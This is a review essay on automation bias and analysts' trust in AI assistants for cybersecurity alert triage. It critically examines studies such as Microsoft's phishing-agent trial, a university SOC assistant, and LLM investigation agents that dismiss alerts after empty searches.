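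Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, studied the wording of an AI tool's recommendations in a simulated security operations centre. Participants triaged a stream of alerts with the tool's recommendations, some of which were misleading. They accepted assertive recommendations more often than hedged ones, and several mentioned the tone when explaining why. Participants who encountered errors early kept checking and overruling the tool after it had improved, while those who had a good start gradually came to accept nearly all its recommendations.

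Both results are plausible, but the paper gives no sample size or statistical tests, and some participants were not security analysts. Everyone also reportedly saw the same alerts in the same order, so it is hard to see how only some people could have encountered errors early. Perhaps only some noticed them, in which case their lasting doubt may reflect better judgement rather than the chance of seeing errors early.

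### Microsoft's phishing trial

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), Bono, who works for Microsoft, tested a Microsoft product that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. The product is an agent, a language-model program that can carry out several steps of a task by itself. It labels each email "malicious" or "not malicious" and gives a short reason.

Bono randomly assigned 167 outside security analysts to three groups. One group of 52 worked without AI. Another 56 saw the AI agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it called malicious at the front of the queue. The remaining 59 saw the emails in the same order without knowing that AI had produced it. Each analyst judged 25 real emails. The agent had made no mistakes on the original sample, so Bono planted one false alarm and one miss in each queue, with a made-up reason for each. He told the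 analysts who saw the verdicts that "malicious" was right about 80% of the time and "not malicious" about 95%, which matched their queues.

| The agent's verdict | Analysts who saw it and agreed | Analysts without AI who reached the same verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 88% | 82% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", correct | 86% | 65% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | 46% | 17% |

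The differences in the top two rows could be due to chance. Bono concludes that analysts did not uncritically accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts. He may be right, but each analyst saw only one planted false alarm, and the trial could easily have missed an increase of 20 points.

The lower two rows show that, for every 25 emails, analysts who saw the verdicts wrongly flagged about four fewer harmless emails (19 × 0.21) and missed 0.29 more malicious ones. They avoided about 14 false alarms for each extra miss. The trial awarded four points for catching a malicious email and one for clearing a harmless one, so by that scoring they were right to agree more with the verdicts. They would have been wrong to do so if a miss did more than about 14 times as much harm as a false alarm, which is quite possible when one email can give an attacker an employee's password.

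On these 20 emails, *d′* works out at about 1.3 without the agent and 1.2 with it, so the analysts were only slightly worse at telling the two kinds of email apart when they had the agent. The main difference was that they wanted stronger evidence before calling an email malicious. The British mammogram readers may have done the same when their software marked nothing.

Microsoft's headline result is that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes and that nobody reviews the emails it labels "not malicious". With the error rates and share of malicious emails in the experiment, the gain was 3.1 times. No analyst actually worked this way. Bono combined their results on the flagged emails with the agent's own verdicts on the rest. By his estimate, skipping those emails accounts for about 80% of the gain. Analysts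 who judged the whole queue took about 50 minutes with the agent and 57 without, a difference that could be chance. (The paper gives the times in seconds, but they add up only as minutes.)

By the same calculation, with the planted error rates, the share of flagged emails that were malicious rose from 42% to 88%. The share of malicious emails found fell from 79% to 70%, but after adjustment for experience the gap was four points and could be due to chance.

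Bono argues that analysts should not review "not malicious" emails, since they mostly agree with the agent's verdict. Microsoft's product already closes those emails automatically. At the trial's rates, an analyst takes 36 minutes to review 20 such emails (1.8 minutes each) and finds the planted miss 54% of the time. By this rough estimate, each extra malicious email found takes a little over an hour, compared with about four minutes for each one found among the flagged emails. An organisation with few analysts may reasonably decide not to review these emails. But if nobody reviews even a sample, the organisation will learn of the agent's misses only when one does harm.

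### Drafts that analysts put their names to

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports how analysts used an assistant on real alerts. Two doctoral students worked in a university's security operations centre for 14 months and built software they called the Companion. It searches the systems an analyst would search, then drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. It cannot change anything on the network. In the last four of those months, six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets, the records in which the centre documents its alerts. The analysts chose the tickets themselves, and three analysts handled 100 of the 108.

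The analysts reused some or all of the draft's text in 98 tickets (91%), but kept its verdict in only 72 (67%). The paper's counts imply this breakdown:

| Verdict in the draft | Closed as benign | Left uncertain | Closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts based many of the changes on local knowledge. Of the 26 uncertain cases they closed as benign, 15 came from one rule about tunnels, which make a private computer reachable from the internet. Tunnels might be alarming in a bank, but the analysts knew that students at this university often set them up, and the software lacked that information.

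In the seven outright disagreements, the draft labelled the activity malicious and the analyst closed it as benign. One draft was clearly wrong. A computer had contacted a harmless website that reports a visitor's internet address, which some malware also does. The alert linked to an example of such malware as background, and the draft described that malware as if it were on the computer. Banstola and colleagues consider the other six to be judgement calls. Five of them depended on how much weight to give a sender's clean reputation when the traffic matched a malware signature. In four of those, the firewall had already blocked the traffic. Since a blocked attack is still an attack, the difference in verdicts may have been less about the facts than about the purpose of labelling something "malicious".

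On another ticket, the draft listed a suspicious web address that was not in the alert or any search result. The model had made it up, and it looked plausible because it fitted the pattern in the alert. The analyst discovered this by asking where the address had come from.

Banstola and colleagues take these corrections as a sign that analysts did not trust the Companion blindly. The evidence supports this for alarming verdicts. But analysts moved 34 of the 36 verdicts they changed towards harmless, and they changed none of the 38 benign verdicts, which may all have been correct. Nobody independently rechecked the tickets, so the study cannot show whether analysts missed an attack that the draft had also missed. In Microsoft's trial, analysts missed nearly half of such cases.

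The analysts hardly used the Companion at first. They normally attached screenshots of their searches to a report, and did not want to accept a written summary that a language model might have made up. The researchers then had the software save a screenshot of each page it looked up. Because the model could produce only text, analysts could quickly tell from a screenshot that a lookup was genuine. They kept at least some of these screenshots in 90% of the later tickets. The Companion's share of the centre's tickets rose from 1.4% in the first four weeks to 48% in the last four, though the researchers also improved the report's layout and the analysts had time to get used to it.

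Easy checking probably mattered, since the analysts had asked for it. But a screenshot confirms only what a lookup returned. When the software wrongly reported malware, it had looked up the malicious file, and a screenshot would have shown a genuine page about that file. To spot the mistake, the analyst had to notice that nothing connected the file to the computer.

When analysts wrote their own instructions for the Companion, the median similarity between its drafts and their final reports was 98%, compared with 70% under the original instructions. Banstola and colleagues conclude that shaping the software made analysts more comfortable trusting it. A simpler explanation is that analysts who have told the software how to lay out a report have less to rewrite, whether or not their trust has changed.

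### When a search finds nothing

A well-written report can recommend closing an alert on almost no evidence. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of organising an agent's investigation on 1,247 alerts from a recorded attack scenario, 225 of which belonged to the attack. The agents searched the logs, then either dismissed each alert or passed it on. All used GPT-4.1, an April 2025 model that newer models have since overtaken.

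The best approach, a single pass with at most three searches, dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the others dismissed more. Having the model review its own decisions made the results worse. One method of self-review corrected 16 mistakes and introduced 79.

The agents did especially badly when their searches returned no records. In one approach, called ReAct, each result guides the next search. It dismissed 30.3% of attack alerts when at least one search found something and 98.6% when none did. An empty result may mean that nothing happened, but it may also mean that the agent searched for the wrong user or the wrong hour. Across all five approaches, 937 dismissals after empty searches were right and 211 were wrong:

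937 ÷ (937 + 211) ≈ 0.82

About 82% of all the alerts were harmless, so these dismissals were no more reliable than dismissing alerts at random. Attacks are far rarer in a working centre, so more dismissals would be correct by chance, and the same habit would look like good judgement.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which separate agents propose, challenge and judge each decision, with stricter requirements for dismissing an alert. It missed 3.1% of attack alerts and passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. But they designed it after studying failures on the same alerts, and two kinds of scanning produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, so it may do worse on other attacks. No analysts took part, so the study cannot show whether people would catch these errors. They would have a better chance if the report listed each search and what it returned, because "No related activity found"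 could describe a thorough search or a single badly chosen one.

### Humanlikeness, accuracy, fluency or workload?

None of this triage research separates the effect of a humanlike manner from other possible causes of overtrust. People can also overtrust a system that lacks one. Radiologists followed wrong advice that was little more than a category number, and Patriot crews fired in response to a symbol on a display.

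The assistants' resemblance to people also doesn't explain why the results differed between benign and malicious verdicts. Microsoft's agent gave written reasons for both, but analysts became clearly more likely to agree only when the verdict was "not malicious". At the university, analysts kept all 38 benign verdicts and 22 of the 30 malicious ones. If people trusted these assistants mainly because they seemed human, they should have trusted both kinds of verdict more.

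Accuracy could explain the difference in Microsoft's trial, since Bono had told analysts that "not malicious" was right more often. So could workload, because an analyst who agrees that an email is harmless can move on to the next one. The university analysts valued the time they saved, which they estimated at about 30% to 50% per ticket. One said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Despite its name, they seem to have used it mainly to produce reports, and they sent a message after the opening request on only 17 of the 108 tickets.

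Malamas and Koutras offer some evidence that fluent text increases trust, but experts can resist this effect when they have the evidence in front of them. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) asked Google's security analysts to compare summaries of 50 past incidents, with access to each case file. The analysts preferred summaries by people to those by a 2024 language model in 61% of comparisons, and found factual errors in the model's version in 42%. But their task was to compare and criticise, which probably made them more careful than they would be with a long queue.

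*LLMs in Cybersecurity* (Pekaric, Zech and Mattson, 2025) offers weaker evidence of overtrust. It describes its study as a controlled experiment, but the study consisted of two exploratory focus groups with 21 master's students in all, and the paper does not report random assignment. Students who could use a language model did better on easy tasks. For example, 88% of them recognised one legitimate email, compared with 18% of the others. On a harder task, students with the model often matched a defence with the wrong threat. The paper suggests that fluent answers can lead people to accept mistakes, but the study did not measure how often students followed wrong advice, so some of these mistakes may have been the students' own.

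Many security practitioners say they are wary of language models. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, analysed 892 Reddit posts about using the models in security work. The posters reported gains in efficiency, but worried about reliability and the time needed to check the output, and seldom let the software act alone. Their stated caution is only limited reassurance, though, because the mammogram readers who said they mistrusted their software still showed automation bias.

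An experiment could separate the causes by giving analysts the same verdicts, right and wrong, in different forms. Some would see a bare label, some an impersonal explanation, and some an equally polished explanation from a named assistant that writes "I". Half of each group would work under time pressure. If analysts accepted more wrong verdicts from the named assistant than from the impersonal explanation, the assistant's humanlike manner would be the likely cause. Until then, a centre worried about overtrust has better reason to make its assistant's searches easy to check than to remove the word "I" from its reports.
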